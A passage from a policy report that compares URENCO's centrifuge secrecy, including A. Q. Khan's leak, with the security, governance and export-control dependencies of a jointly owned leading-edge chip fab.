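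The inverters were equally awkward. In a simple motor, each cycle of the current turns the rotor once, so ordinary 50-hertz electricity produces 50 turns a second. Britain's 1978 controls covered inverters with outputs of 600 to 2,000 hertz, which would turn the same motor 600 to 2,000 times a second. Textile machines can also need high speeds, so an order for inverters did not prove that the buyer was building centrifuges.

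Khan's job at FDO had given him some of the contacts he needed. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman, visited FDO in connection with Khan's work on welding pipes and became one of his most important suppliers. A Dutch court sentenced Slebos to 12 months in prison in 1985 for illegal exports, and another convicted him again two decades later. FDO itself was investigated for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request, according to the company's former lawyer, but was acquitted.

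*Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) recounts that by the time Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Khan and his associates had expanded their buying operation to sell centrifuges and weapon designs too. It gives his motives as money, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology. Buyers in Iran and Libya received the P-1, a Pakistani centrifuge with some parts that resemble the 4-M's, according to specialists cited by Stop Wapenhandel. Khan admitted in 2004 that he had passed nuclear secrets to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

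### Whether joint ownership caused the leak

Joint ownership made the leak more damaging because the partners shared their technology, which let a worker at a Dutch contractor read about a German centrifuge. It also created the job that gave Khan access, since the partners worked in three languages and needed someone to read technical documents in full and translate them.

Sharing a secret also gives it more places to leak from. Suppose each country has a 1% chance each year of a serious leak, independent of the others. Over ten years, a design that only one country holds has about a 10% chance of getting out:

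1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

If three countries hold it, the chance rises to about 26%:

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

These percentages are invented, but they show why partners need to care about one another's security as well as their own. URENCO's partners had limited influence over it. Lamont told parliament in June 1979 that the three governments agreed on the rules and each applied them on its own territory (Hansard 1979). Britain could therefore lose its secrets in Amsterdam even if it followed the rules perfectly at Capenhurst.

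However, a purely Dutch programme could have made most of the same mistakes. FDO was a Dutch company working on Dutch designs, and Dutch officials handled Khan's clearance. FDO also seems to have been careless before it had any foreign partners' secrets to protect. In 1987 it emerged that two Czech trainees might also have had access to all of its secret centrifuge research from 1968, two years before the partners signed the Treaty of Almelo.

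The partnership also gave the Dutch a safeguard that a national programme would have lacked. The Joint Committee's decisions had to be unanimous, so British or German officials could have refused Khan access if the Dutch had asked the committee about him, but they didn't ask. Joint ownership explains why Khan could learn about a German machine, but the Dutch were at fault for letting him in and staying silent afterwards.

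### What changed after 1979

At the June 1979 meeting the three governments told URENCO to review its security, including its arrangements with subcontractors. They considered its report in September and concluded that the existing rules were adequate in principle. The main change was that security authorities in all three countries would report regularly to the Joint Committee on whether companies were obeying the rules. Experts also studied possible improvements to the details, which the governments kept secret.

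Better monitoring was a sensible response, because the rule that should have stopped Khan already existed. But each government still enforced the rules in its own country, so the committee depended on honest reports from the authorities it was checking.

Governments also made it harder to buy centrifuge parts. In early 1979 Britain extended its controls on inverters to inverter components and to equipment for making centrifuge parts. After the Dutch economics ministry reprimanded the customs service for negligence over the steel tubes, customs officers began to check goods with both civilian and nuclear uses more closely. European Union rules have covered such goods since 1994. Their "catch-all" clause lets a government require a licence for an item that is not on a control list if it suspects misuse, which would help with an order for ordinary-looking tubes.

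By 2006, according to Brinkhorst, security at URENCO was much stronger and buyers for weapons programmes had mostly stopped trying to get the most advanced equipment from the West. The reforms may have worked less well in their first years. Agents of both Iraq and Pakistan stole URENCO's technology in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Khan left in 1975, so the dates suggest that Iraq's theft came later, possibly after the governments had tightened their checks.

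Brinkhorst told parliament that knowledge in someone's head was much harder to control than goods, and that a general ban on passing it on would also stop useful research. The Netherlands screened foreign students and researchers in sensitive fields but did not exclude whole nationalities, partly because it needed their skills.

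## Whether a jointly owned fab could keep its process secrets

A jointly owned fab could keep its process recipes from its co-owners, but not from the engineers who run it. ETC could keep its centrifuge secrets from both owners and operators because the machines run sealed for years. A fab's engineers measure wafers and adjust machines every day, which requires them to see much of the information a thief would want.

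Most of the people behind the known thefts of chip secrets were current or recent employees of the company they stole from. A joint fab's security would therefore depend mainly on how well the operator controlled its staff and suppliers. The number of shareholders would matter less, unless shareholders sent people to work in the plant.

### What a fab has to protect

A chip designer such as Nvidia sends the fab a file that describes every layer of its chip. The fab uses the file to make masks, the patterned plates from which lithography machines print each layer. The people who prepare the masks need the whole file. Engineers who trace defects need parts of it, and most other staff don't need it. Co-owners don't need it either, though one with its own chip designers might want to see a competitor's file.

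Splitting production between two plants can hide some of the design even from the fab. One plant makes the transistors and another adds the upper layers of wiring, so neither has the complete circuit. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research office, funded work on this in the 2010s. Splitting production adds cost and another chance for errors, which makes it unattractive for chips that are already hard to make.

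Process recipes are harder to hide. The engineer in charge of an etching step has to know its settings, and usually something about the steps before and after it. A fab can divide the recipe so that most people see only their own part, but a smaller group, the integration engineers, has to see nearly all of it to understand how the steps fit together.

Toolmakers have their own secrets to protect. ASML's customers use its lithography machines without receiving the designs, and ASML's technicians do much of the maintenance. The machines are a kind of black box, but they need their maker's staff nearby. The IAEA group's second level of access, assembly and maintenance, had no clear example among enrichment plants. In a fab, toolmakers' technicians would have this level of access, and they can learn how the fab uses their machines while they work.

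The last kind of secret is the experience engineers use to raise yield. An engineer may remember, for example, that failures in a ring near the edge of the wafer once came from a worn part in a particular machine. Much of this experience is never written down. In the earlier example, halving the defects raised the number of good AI chips on a wafer from 12 to 27. At 50,000 wafers a month and $1,110 a chip, those 15 extra chips per wafer are worth about $830 million a month.

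| What the fab protects | Who must see it | Can the fab hide it from co-owners? | Can it hide it from its own staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' designs | Mask makers and some defect engineers | Yes | From most of them |
| Process recipes | Engineers for each step, and a few who see the whole sequence | Yes | Only by dividing it up |
| Toolmakers' know-how | The toolmakers' technicians | Yes | Mostly |
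| Experience of raising yield | The engineers who have it | Yes, unless co-owners send staff | No |

### Why a fab cannot run sealed

Chipmaking machines drift. Suppose an etching machine has to remove 100 nanometres of material, and engineers expect it to remove 2 nanometres a second, so they set it to run for 50 seconds. Residue builds up inside the chamber, and the next measurement shows that the machine removed only 96 nanometres, or 1.92 a second. Control software normally gives a new measurement only part of the weight, in case it was a fluke. If it counts for half:

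New estimate = 0.5 × 1.92 + 0.5 × 2.00 = 1.96 nanometres a second

New time = 100 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 51 seconds

Software can make this correction without showing anyone the numbers. The owner of a process could therefore encrypt its recipes and let local staff load wafers into the machines without being able to read the settings. On an ordinary day, much of a fab could probably run this way.

The arrangement would fail when something went wrong, because someone who could not see the recipe could not find the cause. If yield fell from 45% to 35%, engineers would have to work out which of a thousand or more steps had changed. They would compare settings, measurements and maintenance records from many machines, then try different settings and measure the results.

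The process owner could have its engineers at home diagnose problems remotely. That would keep more of the recipe from local staff, but it could slow repairs, and the fab in the earlier example has fixed costs of about $16 million a day. Local staff would also have to make the changes and would learn from them. An enrichment plant rarely has to make this choice.

### One company runs the plant and the others take wafers

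In practice, the closest equivalent to a black box is a fab that one company operates while its co-owners receive wafers. This resembles Eurodif, where France ran the plant and its partners took fuel. The co-owners would need to know how many wafers the fab made, what they cost and how many chips worked. An independent auditor could confirm those figures without showing the co-owners any machine settings.

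TSMC's plants abroad come close to this arrangement. TSMC wholly owns its Arizona company, while its companies in Kumamoto and Dresden have minority shareholders. In each case, TSMC brings a process it developed in Taiwan and keeps control of it. The Taiwanese government had approved $44 billion of investment in TSMC's American operations by July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026).

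TSMC's agreements with Sony, Bosch and its other partners are confidential, so outsiders can't check exactly what the partners may see. As customers, the partners would normally get a process design kit, a set of files that describes how small the features on a chip can be and how its transistors behave. Designers need the kit to design a working chip, but it doesn't explain how to carry out the manufacturing process. The fab also gives the kit to customers who own no shares.

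Local staff see far more than shareholders do. TSMC sent hundreds of American recruits to its Taiwanese fabs for training and brought experienced employees from Taiwan to Arizona. The Americans need this knowledge to run the plant. They may each see only their own part of the recipe, but they take some of the experience with them when they change jobs.

A joint fab would differ from both enrichment models mainly in having to share its process secrets with local engineers. France kept its barriers at home, and ETC kept its centrifuges closed. If a group of states invited TSMC to build a fab in Spain, for example, TSMC could keep its recipes from the Spanish government but would have to teach them, piece by piece, to Spanish engineers. Some governments would consider that training the best reason to host the plant.

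### What Taiwan lets TSMC take abroad

Taiwan's government can also limit which process TSMC brings to a plant abroad. Older rules kept plants abroad at least two generations behind those in Taiwan. The government then relaxed these rules and said companies should decide for themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad*. When parliament amended the investment law in April 2025, the premier confirmed a new limit, known as N-1, that allowed plants abroad to use only the previous generation, as heise's *Now official* reported.

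Officials later described a stricter rule, N-2, which would keep plants abroad two generations behind. How strict it would be depends on how officials count generations. According to Tom's Hardware, Lin Fa-cheng, the deputy head of Taiwan's science council, said that if TSMC developed a 1.2- or 1.4-nanometre process at home, only its 1.6-nanometre process could go abroad. That process is two steps behind the 1.2-nanometre one but only one step behind the 1.4-nanometre one.

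A 3-nanometre fab in Japan satisfies the rule under almost any way of counting process generations. In March 2026 Taiwan's economics ministry let TSMC use that process at its second Kumamoto fab, which should open in 2028 and make 15,000 wafers a month, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026). By 2028, TSMC should have its 2-nanometre and 1.4-nanometre processes running in Taiwan.

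TSMC's plans for Arizona are harder to reconcile with the rule. In July 2026 the company added $100 billion to them, for a total of $265 billion. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 chip and packaging plants in the full programme. The four additional wafer fabs are to use 2-nanometre and more advanced processes, according to Focus Taiwan (2026), but TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, gave no firm timetable. If the fabs open late enough, those processes will no longer be the newest, and the plan could go ahead without breaking the rule.

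The Taiwanese cabinet responded that TSMC's most advanced technology and most of its capacity would stay in Taiwan. It pointed to 13 leading-edge and packaging plants that TSMC plans to build there, where it already runs 19, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). In September, after reports that TSMC planned a second American site, in Texas, Wu Cheng-wen, the head of the science council, said the policy of keeping TSMC's research in Taiwan would never change (三立新聞網's *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區 吳誠文：根留台灣不會改變* (2026)).

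#### The law behind the policy

The legal basis is weaker than these statements suggest. Before 2025, Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation required approval only for foreign investments above NT$1.5 billion, about $46 million. The amended article also covers investments in certain countries, industries or technologies that might harm national security or economic development, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The amended Article 22 doesn't mention N-1 or N-2.

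The rest of the amendment took effect on 7 May 2025, but the cabinet has to set a separate date for Article 22, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026). The ministry had not yet written the detailed rules, according to *Taiwan blends semiconductor innovation and regulation to stay ahead*, a legal summary posted by Nenni. Article 22 therefore appears not to have taken effect as of late 2026. The ministry meanwhile reviews each large investment, as it did for Kumamoto and Arizona.

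The fines in the new article range from NT$50,000 to NT$1 million (about $31,000) per violation, which would hardly affect TSMC. The government's main power is to refuse an investment, or to order a company to stop or withdraw one.

The rule would limit how advanced a process TSMC could contribute to a joint fab. A plant that opened outside Taiwan in 2029 would probably get a 2-nanometre process at best, and perhaps only 3-nanometre. The plant would earn less as a result, but a leak would also do less damage, because TSMC would already be making better chips in Taiwan.

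### The theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets

The best-documented recent theft came through one of TSMC's suppliers. Chen Li-ming had worked on yield at a TSMC fab before he joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat, etch and clean wafers, and the company wanted TSMC to use more of them for the newest TSMC processes.

From August 2023, Chen Li-ming asked two former colleagues, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to open internal files on their work laptops and photographed the screens with his phone. Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database. Between May 2024 and June 2025, he logged in with colleagues' passwords without their knowledge, photographed confidential files and sent them on, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026).

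The photographs covered the 2-nanometre process and experimental results, including information about etching machines. Tokyo Electron could use this information to test and improve its own equipment. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reported that investigators also found TSMC files on manufacturing below 14 nanometres, and on related equipment and chemical processes, in Tokyo Electron's cloud storage.

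TSMC noticed irregularities during an internal investigation and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025, nearly two years after the photography began. In April 2026 the courts gave Chen Li-ming ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh six, Wu three and Ko two. These were the first convictions under Taiwan's 2022 law on core technologies, according to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026). The Supreme Court rejected the last two appeals on 30 July (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026).

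A Tokyo Electron employee accused of destroying evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence. The court fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million, about $4.8 million, but agreed to suspend the fine if the company paid NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury.

The motive is still a little puzzling. The court found that Chen Li-ming took the secrets to do better at his job and that Tokyo Electron had failed to supervise its employees, according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*. Industry veterans told Fortune (2025) that they saw no clear reason for Tokyo Electron to risk its relationship with TSMC over a theft. Both can be true, because an employee who wants to win orders may take a risk that would make no sense for the company.

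In another case, which has no known verdict yet, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees in July 2026 for allegedly stealing confidential technology to transfer it to China (Chen, DIGITIMES, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). One of them, a former deputy manager, allegedly copied 21 documents. TSMC's own monitoring apparently did not expose the case; prosecutors found it while investigating a suspected espionage network with ties to the Chinese military (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*).

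### Samsung's memory chips and ASML's machines

CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016, makes DRAM, the memory that holds the data a computer is working on. South Korean prosecutors accuse it of building its business partly on Samsung's technology. In February 2025 a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing CXMT information about an 18-nanometre process.

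While investigating that leak, prosecutors found signs of a larger one, and in December 2025 they charged ten more people. They said a Samsung researcher who was about to join CXMT had copied hundreds of process steps by hand, leaving no download or printout for Samsung's security system to detect. Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won, more than $1 billion, developing the process. According to the prosecutors, CXMT adapted the process to its own machines and in 2023 became the first Chinese company to mass-produce memory of that generation.

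ASML has suffered several thefts, though no one is known to have obtained a complete lithography machine through them. Some of its American software engineers left to found a competitor, XTAL, and took source code for programs that correct chip patterns before printing. A California jury awarded ASML $223 million in 2018, but XTAL went bankrupt, so ASML could not expect to collect much of it.

ASML disclosed in its annual report for 2022 that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. It told the authorities but did not consider the loss material to its business, and no trial is publicly known. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP to three years in prison. He had copied files and shared them with a contact in Russia.

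### How much a stolen recipe helps

CXMT gained so much from Samsung's recipe because it also had a fab full of suitable machines and had hired engineers who understood what the steps were for. A recipe written for one set of machines has to be adjusted for another, and former Samsung staff could make those adjustments. Even so, according to prosecutors, CXMT took about seven years from its founding to mass-produce the more advanced memory.

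Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory company, stalled after it lost access to American machines. It had planned to make DRAM with technology developed by UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that had hired engineers from the American company Micron. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to receiving a Micron trade secret and paid a $60 million fine, though an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. By then the dispute hardly mattered to Jinhua's plant, because the United States had cut the company off from American machines and technicians in October 2018 and its plans for mass production had stalled within months.

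Tokyo Electron's staff wanted to know how TSMC used etching machines so that Tokyo Electron could sell TSMC more of them, a narrower aim than making a 2-nanometre chip. A few photographs can be very useful to a company that already understands most of the subject.

Experienced people may be more valuable than files. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which could produce the light but had not yet made working chips. Nobody could have built it from documents alone, and the team also had parts from older machines to study.

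Chipmaking secrets also lose value faster than centrifuge secrets. Centrifuge designs from the 1970s were still useful to Iran and Libya decades later, because an old machine can still enrich uranium to weapons grade. A leading-edge chip recipe loses part of its value each time a new node arrives. A fab that kept its secrets for five years would protect most of its commercial lead, whereas five years would have been a poor result for URENCO. States that wanted to keep AI chips from a rival for longer than five years could not rely on secrecy alone.

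### Closing Khan's routes

Each of the weaknesses that let Khan take URENCO's secrets could occur in a fab, usually in a more modern form.

| Weakness Khan used | What it could look like in a fab | Useful controls |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor with weaker security | A toolmaker's employee asks former colleagues for files | Show suppliers only data from their own machines; audit their storage; make them pay for leaks |
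| Access without proper approval | An engineer uses a colleague's password | Tie each login to a person and a device; check permission every time a file opens |
| Documents leaving the site | Phone photographs or handwritten notes | Open sensitive files only in rooms without phones; mark each screen with the user's name; divide the recipe |
| Ignored warnings | A manager dismisses a report about a friend | Let staff report outside the company; tell every owner within days |

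Contractors are probably the hardest problem, because a fab can't do without them. TSMC needs Tokyo Electron's engineers to know a fair amount about its process, or their machines won't work well. It can give them the information formally, one machine at a time, and keep a record. It could also ask suppliers not to assign a former TSMC employee to its account for a year or two. Taiwan's labour law lets employers restrict former employees from joining a competitor for up to two years, which is close to the life of a node.

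Taiwan holds suppliers partly responsible for stolen secrets. Under its 2022 law, people who steal secrets about chip processes of 14 nanometres and below for certain foreign interests face three to twelve years in prison. Prosecutors used the law against Tokyo Electron itself because it had not supervised Chen Li-ming well enough. The fine was small for Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, so the risk of losing TSMC as a customer was probably a stronger deterrent. The owners of a joint fab could write compensation for leaks into their purchase contracts and set it high enough to deter suppliers.

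The password trick shows why vetting staff is not enough. Chen Wei-chieh had passed whatever checks TSMC made when it hired him, and the fault lay in a system that accepted someone else's login. A fingerprint reader or a personal security key would have made that harder. Software could also flag an engineer who normally opens 20 files a week, all about etching, but opens 300 in one night.

Electronic controls won't catch a researcher who copies recipes into a notebook. The fab can limit how much any one person is able to copy, though this makes it harder for engineers to solve problems that involve several steps. It will also have to pay its most knowledgeable people well enough that they don't want to leave. This may be the most effective security measure, because engineers who leave take what they remember with them.

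### Whether more owners mean more leaks

At least one chipmaker has lost secrets through a partner's employee. Toshiba and SanDisk shared memory production at Yokkaichi in Japan, in a venture that Kioxia now continues. In 2008 a SanDisk engineer who worked there copied Toshiba's confidential data and then joined the South Korean company Hynix. Police arrested him in 2014, and in 2015 a Tokyo court sentenced him to five years in prison. Hynix, by then renamed SK Hynix, settled Toshiba's claim for $278 million.

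Partners can also quarrel over who may use what they developed together, and ownership becomes harder to establish as more partners contribute. IBM and GlobalFoundries worked together on chip processes in New York State for years. In 2023 GlobalFoundries sued IBM, alleging that IBM had unlawfully passed their shared secrets to Intel and to Rapidus, which IBM was helping to develop a 2-nanometre process. The companies settled in 2025 before a court had decided the case.

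Neither case shows that ownership itself causes leaks. The SanDisk engineer could copy the files because he worked in the plant, whereas a shareholder that only receives wafers has nothing comparable to steal. TSMC and Samsung also lost secrets from processes they owned alone.

A rough calculation separates the two risks. Suppose 2,000 people at a fab can see valuable parts of the process, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking them in any year. The fab then faces about a 2% chance of a leak each year. Five co-owners now send 20 engineers each:

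| Arrangement | Chance of a leak each year |
|---|---|
| Operator's staff only | 2.0% |
| 100 co-owners' engineers join, and are as reliable as the rest | 2.1% |
| The 100 are ten times as likely to leak | 3.0% |
| As above, but joint monitoring halves the risk from the operator's staff | 2.0% |
| No co-owners' engineers, and the same joint monitoring | 1.0% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a hundred extra people hardly matter if they are as trustworthy as everyone else, but matter a good deal if their governments or employers want the technology. Those governments and employers may well want it, since that could be why they joined the venture.

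People who favour joint sites point out that partners watch one another. The IAEA expert group made this case for multinational enrichment plants, where colleagues from several countries would make it harder for the host to produce bomb material secretly. The argument is weaker for chips. A host that diverts uranium has to change how the plant runs, and its colleagues may notice, but an engineer can photograph a screen without changing anything others can see.

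Joint monitoring could still reduce the delays that made several leaks worse. TSMC took almost two years to notice the photography, and the Dutch took longer to tell their partners about Khan. An operator may prefer to keep quiet about a leak that embarrasses it or worries its customers, but auditors chosen by the co-owners would have less reason to conceal it.

The auditors could check who had opened each file, when, and on which device without seeing the recipes, because a code number would replace each file's name and contents. If an engineer's pattern of access changed suddenly, they could ask the operator for an explanation and report to every owner if the operator gave none. The auditors would be a target for thieves, since access records show which engineers know the most, but a thief could not make a chip from those records.

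## Who would vote, and who could veto, in a jointly owned fab

The owners of a joint fab should probably make most decisions by a large majority of the shares and give each government a veto only on a few security questions. Whatever they decided, they would still need the cooperation of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Companies in those countries supply the machines, spare parts and software that keep a fab working, and their governments can block the exports.

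### Two voting rules

Any government on URENCO's Joint Committee can block a decision. At Eurodif, France owned the enrichment process. By 1980 it also owned most of the capital, so its partners could not outvote it on ordinary business.

To compare the two rules, suppose five states own a fab. The state whose company provides the manufacturing process holds 52%, the share Forethought proposed for the United States in a joint AI project. The other four hold 12% each.

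| Decision | Unanimity among governments | Control by the technology holder |
|---|---|---|
| Building for a new process node | Protects owners that don't want to pay; stalls when one of them is short of money | Lets the holder choose the node that suits its own customers; stalls if partners refuse to contribute |
| Admitting an owner | Protects existing owners' security; stalls over unrelated quarrels | Lets the holder pick its investors; stalls if a toolmaker's government objects |
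| Dividing chips in a shortage | Protects owners that gain from the existing shares; stalls because any change hurts someone | Favours the holder's own chip designers; stalls if partners stop paying |
| Supplying a military or frontier-AI customer | Gives the most cautious government the last word; stalls over what counts as military use | Favours the holder's armed forces and AI companies; stalls if Washington refuses a licence |

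#### Paying for the next node

URENCO's governments leave most investment decisions to the company's board. Their joint committee has a say when a technical change is likely to affect the centrifuge's commercial prospects, according to the treaty text in *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971). A leading-edge fab would face a comparable change every two or three years.

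Suppose each government has a 90% chance of agreeing to any given node, independently of the others. Three governments would all agree 73% of the time, but five would do so only 59% of the time. The five would have about a 12% chance of getting through four nodes in a row without a veto. (The 90% is invented, and governments that had already spent billions on the fab might agree more readily.)

If the technology holder decided alone, its partners would have to pay for a technical judgement they could not check, as Eurodif's partners did. The holder could win the vote with its 52%, but it could not easily make another country's parliament provide the money.

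A two-thirds majority of the shares would work better. The holder and one partner have only 64%, so the holder would need two partners to agree, and any three partners could block a proposal. An owner that lost a vote on a new production line could stay out of it, receiving none of its chips but keeping its share of the old line. If the new line cost $10 billion and one partner stayed out, each of the other three partners would pay $1.36 billion instead of $1.2 billion, and the holder would pay $5.9 billion instead of $5.2 billion.

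#### Admitting an owner

URENCO's founders said they were ready to work with other countries, and Article IX of their treaty lets them sign joint agreements to do so. But URENCO itself has always been owned solely by parties from the three founding countries.

A veto over new owners makes more sense than one over investment, because a fab can keep running without a new owner. It causes trouble mainly when an existing owner wants to sell, as E.ON and RWE found at URENCO. If the governments rejected a buyer, the charter could require them to buy the stake themselves at an independently assessed price.

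The veto should also cover indirect owners. Otherwise, an owner could use a holding company like Sofidif to bring in a state that the others would have refused.

#### Dividing chips in a shortage

A power company that cannot get enough enrichment from one supplier can often buy from another. The IAEA expert group described a Finnish nuclear plant that had bought enrichment from three companies within two years. A co-owner of the fab that was short of leading-edge AI chips would have far fewer other suppliers.

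Suppose a fault cuts the fab's yearly output from 600,000 wafers to 420,000. If everyone takes the same 30% cut, the technology holder gets 218,400 wafers and each partner gets 50,400. If the holder can fill its own order first, it takes its usual 312,000 and leaves each partner 27,000. Each partner would then receive about 6% of the wafers but still owe 12% of the fixed costs.

The owners should therefore agree before the fab opens that a shortage will cut every owner's allocation by the same percentage, so that nobody has to vote during one. The rule needs to cover the queue as well as the number of wafers, since a fab can rush one customer's order ahead of another's. Owners could still sell or lend their allocations to one another.

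#### Supplying an army or an AI laboratory

A delay as long as the one over URENCO's sale to Brazil would last longer than a process node usually stays at the leading edge.

A veto that covered only sales to outsiders would also leave an owner free to take its ordinary share of chips and give them to its army. URENCO's partners have few formal means to refuse one another, as Britain's 2026 request for help with submarine fuel showed. The fab's owners would therefore have to specify in the charter whether the veto covers their own use. Without a veto on military use by the owners, the partners might find that they were helping to pay for a military programme their voters opposed.

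Voting on customers one at a time would be slow under either rule, and the same AI chip can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory. Belfield proposes letting countries import the most advanced chips only if they have a certified system for regulating frontier AI (the most capable models). A fab could similarly sell without a vote to any customer that accepted agreed inspections. Governments would then vote only on exceptions, which should include every military order.

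Even if all five owners approved a customer, they might still need permission from the American government. In 2020 the United States began requiring companies anywhere in the world to get a licence if they used American technology to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

### Governments that can stop the machines

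URENCO's founders had each developed centrifuges before they began working together, so they could build and extend their plants without asking an outside government for machines. No group of states could build or extend a leading-edge fab without asking an outside government for machines.

Fabs still depend on toolmakers after the machines arrive. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts think the tools in China's most advanced fabs would stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk is more sceptical, because the companies hire local engineers who could keep doing the work for other employers. It expects spare parts to be a greater problem, and thinks lithography machines would be the hardest for China to replace.

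#### The controls in late 2026

Current controls on chipmaking tools mainly target China. As of mid-2026, Washington had made no substantive changes to its rules since December 2024. Those rules bar American toolmakers from servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs, while the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do so. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and the Dutch government has limited exports of some older deep ultraviolet machines since 2023 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Japan has also negotiated terms with Washington on aligning its controls.

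Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over foreign-made equipment that relies on American software, technology or components. That includes the vast majority of allied toolmakers' products, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*.

Congress is close to using this power against allies that do not follow its lead. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The version first introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would also have American agencies publish regulations every year.

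According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. It was not yet law. Negotiators had replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it" (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of European Union trade ministers (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). If the U.S. export control bill passes, the Dutch government plans to consider European countermeasures and ask Washington not to enforce it (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026).

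Western European governments won such an argument in 1982. The Reagan administration had ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. The governments told companies on their territory to continue, and the administration withdrew the order a few months later.

#### Who needs to be inside

| Country | What the fab needs from it | Best arrangement |
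|---|---|---|
| United States | Etching, deposition and measuring machines; design software; components inside other countries' machines | Member |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, with their parts and servicing | Member |
| Japan | Machines that coat, etch and clean wafers | Member or supply treaty |
| Germany | Parts from Zeiss and Trumpf for ASML's machines | Supply treaty |
| Taiwan, if TSMC provides the process | Permission to use the process abroad | Member or separate agreement |

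Membership gives a government a reason to keep the fab open, because it would lose its own chips if it cut off the fab's equipment. Membership matters most for the Netherlands, whose company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, and for the United States, whose export rules also cover equipment made in other countries. Japan is already paying for Rapidus and may not want to finance a competitor, so a supply treaty might suit it better.

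A supply treaty would commit its signatories to license machines, spare parts, software and servicing for as long as the fab operated. It would list the only grounds for suspending those licenses and require several months' notice. URENCO and Orano have a comparable right to centrifuges from ETC. The IAEA group thought that dependable supply guarantees also needed a back-up supplier. Extreme ultraviolet machines have no back-up supplier, so the fab's only safeguard would be to store spare parts.

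Such a treaty could still fail under political pressure. In May 2025 the American government told makers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement about six weeks later, in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. The software restrictions had become leverage in a separate dispute, in which China could also withhold materials.

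These dependencies are a serious problem for any group that wants a fab so that it doesn't depend on the United States. Abecassis and colleagues argued in November 2025 that mid-sized powers should develop AI together because countries that rely on American or Chinese systems risk losing access to them. A fab built for the same reason would still need American licences, so it could not give its owners the independence from American control that URENCO could give its founders in enrichment.

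### A fab among allies

Allies would find it easiest to get the machines and already have some experience protecting one another's secrets. A fab that sent China its best chips would also undermine the American policy of denying China the means to make them. The MATCH Act's Senate sponsors want to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" tools that they cannot build themselves, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

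The European Union's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said after the November 2026 meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing". A joint fab could give the governments a practical reason to agree, because its committee would need one set of rules on customers and servicing.

A fab might last for decades, and it is hard to decide who will count as an ally for that long. In January 2025 the United States named 18 partner countries that could import advanced AI chips without a licence and proposed limits on most others, then withdrew the plan in May. Iran looked like a good partner for France when it joined Eurodif in 1975, four years before its revolution. A charter should therefore make a member's rights depend on its conduct, such as obeying the common export rules and admitting inspectors, and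 let the other members suspend one that stops complying.

### A fab that includes China

If China were left out of the fab, it would keep building its own fabs. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their tools faster. Dassen has a commercial interest in this argument, since ASML earned nearly a third of its 2025 revenue in China, but the argument fits Glaser's view that supply arrangements last only if the excluded states broadly support them. Any international limit on AI computing power would also need China's consent, and a share in a fab could be part of what China received in return. China's partners would at least know how many chips it got from that share.

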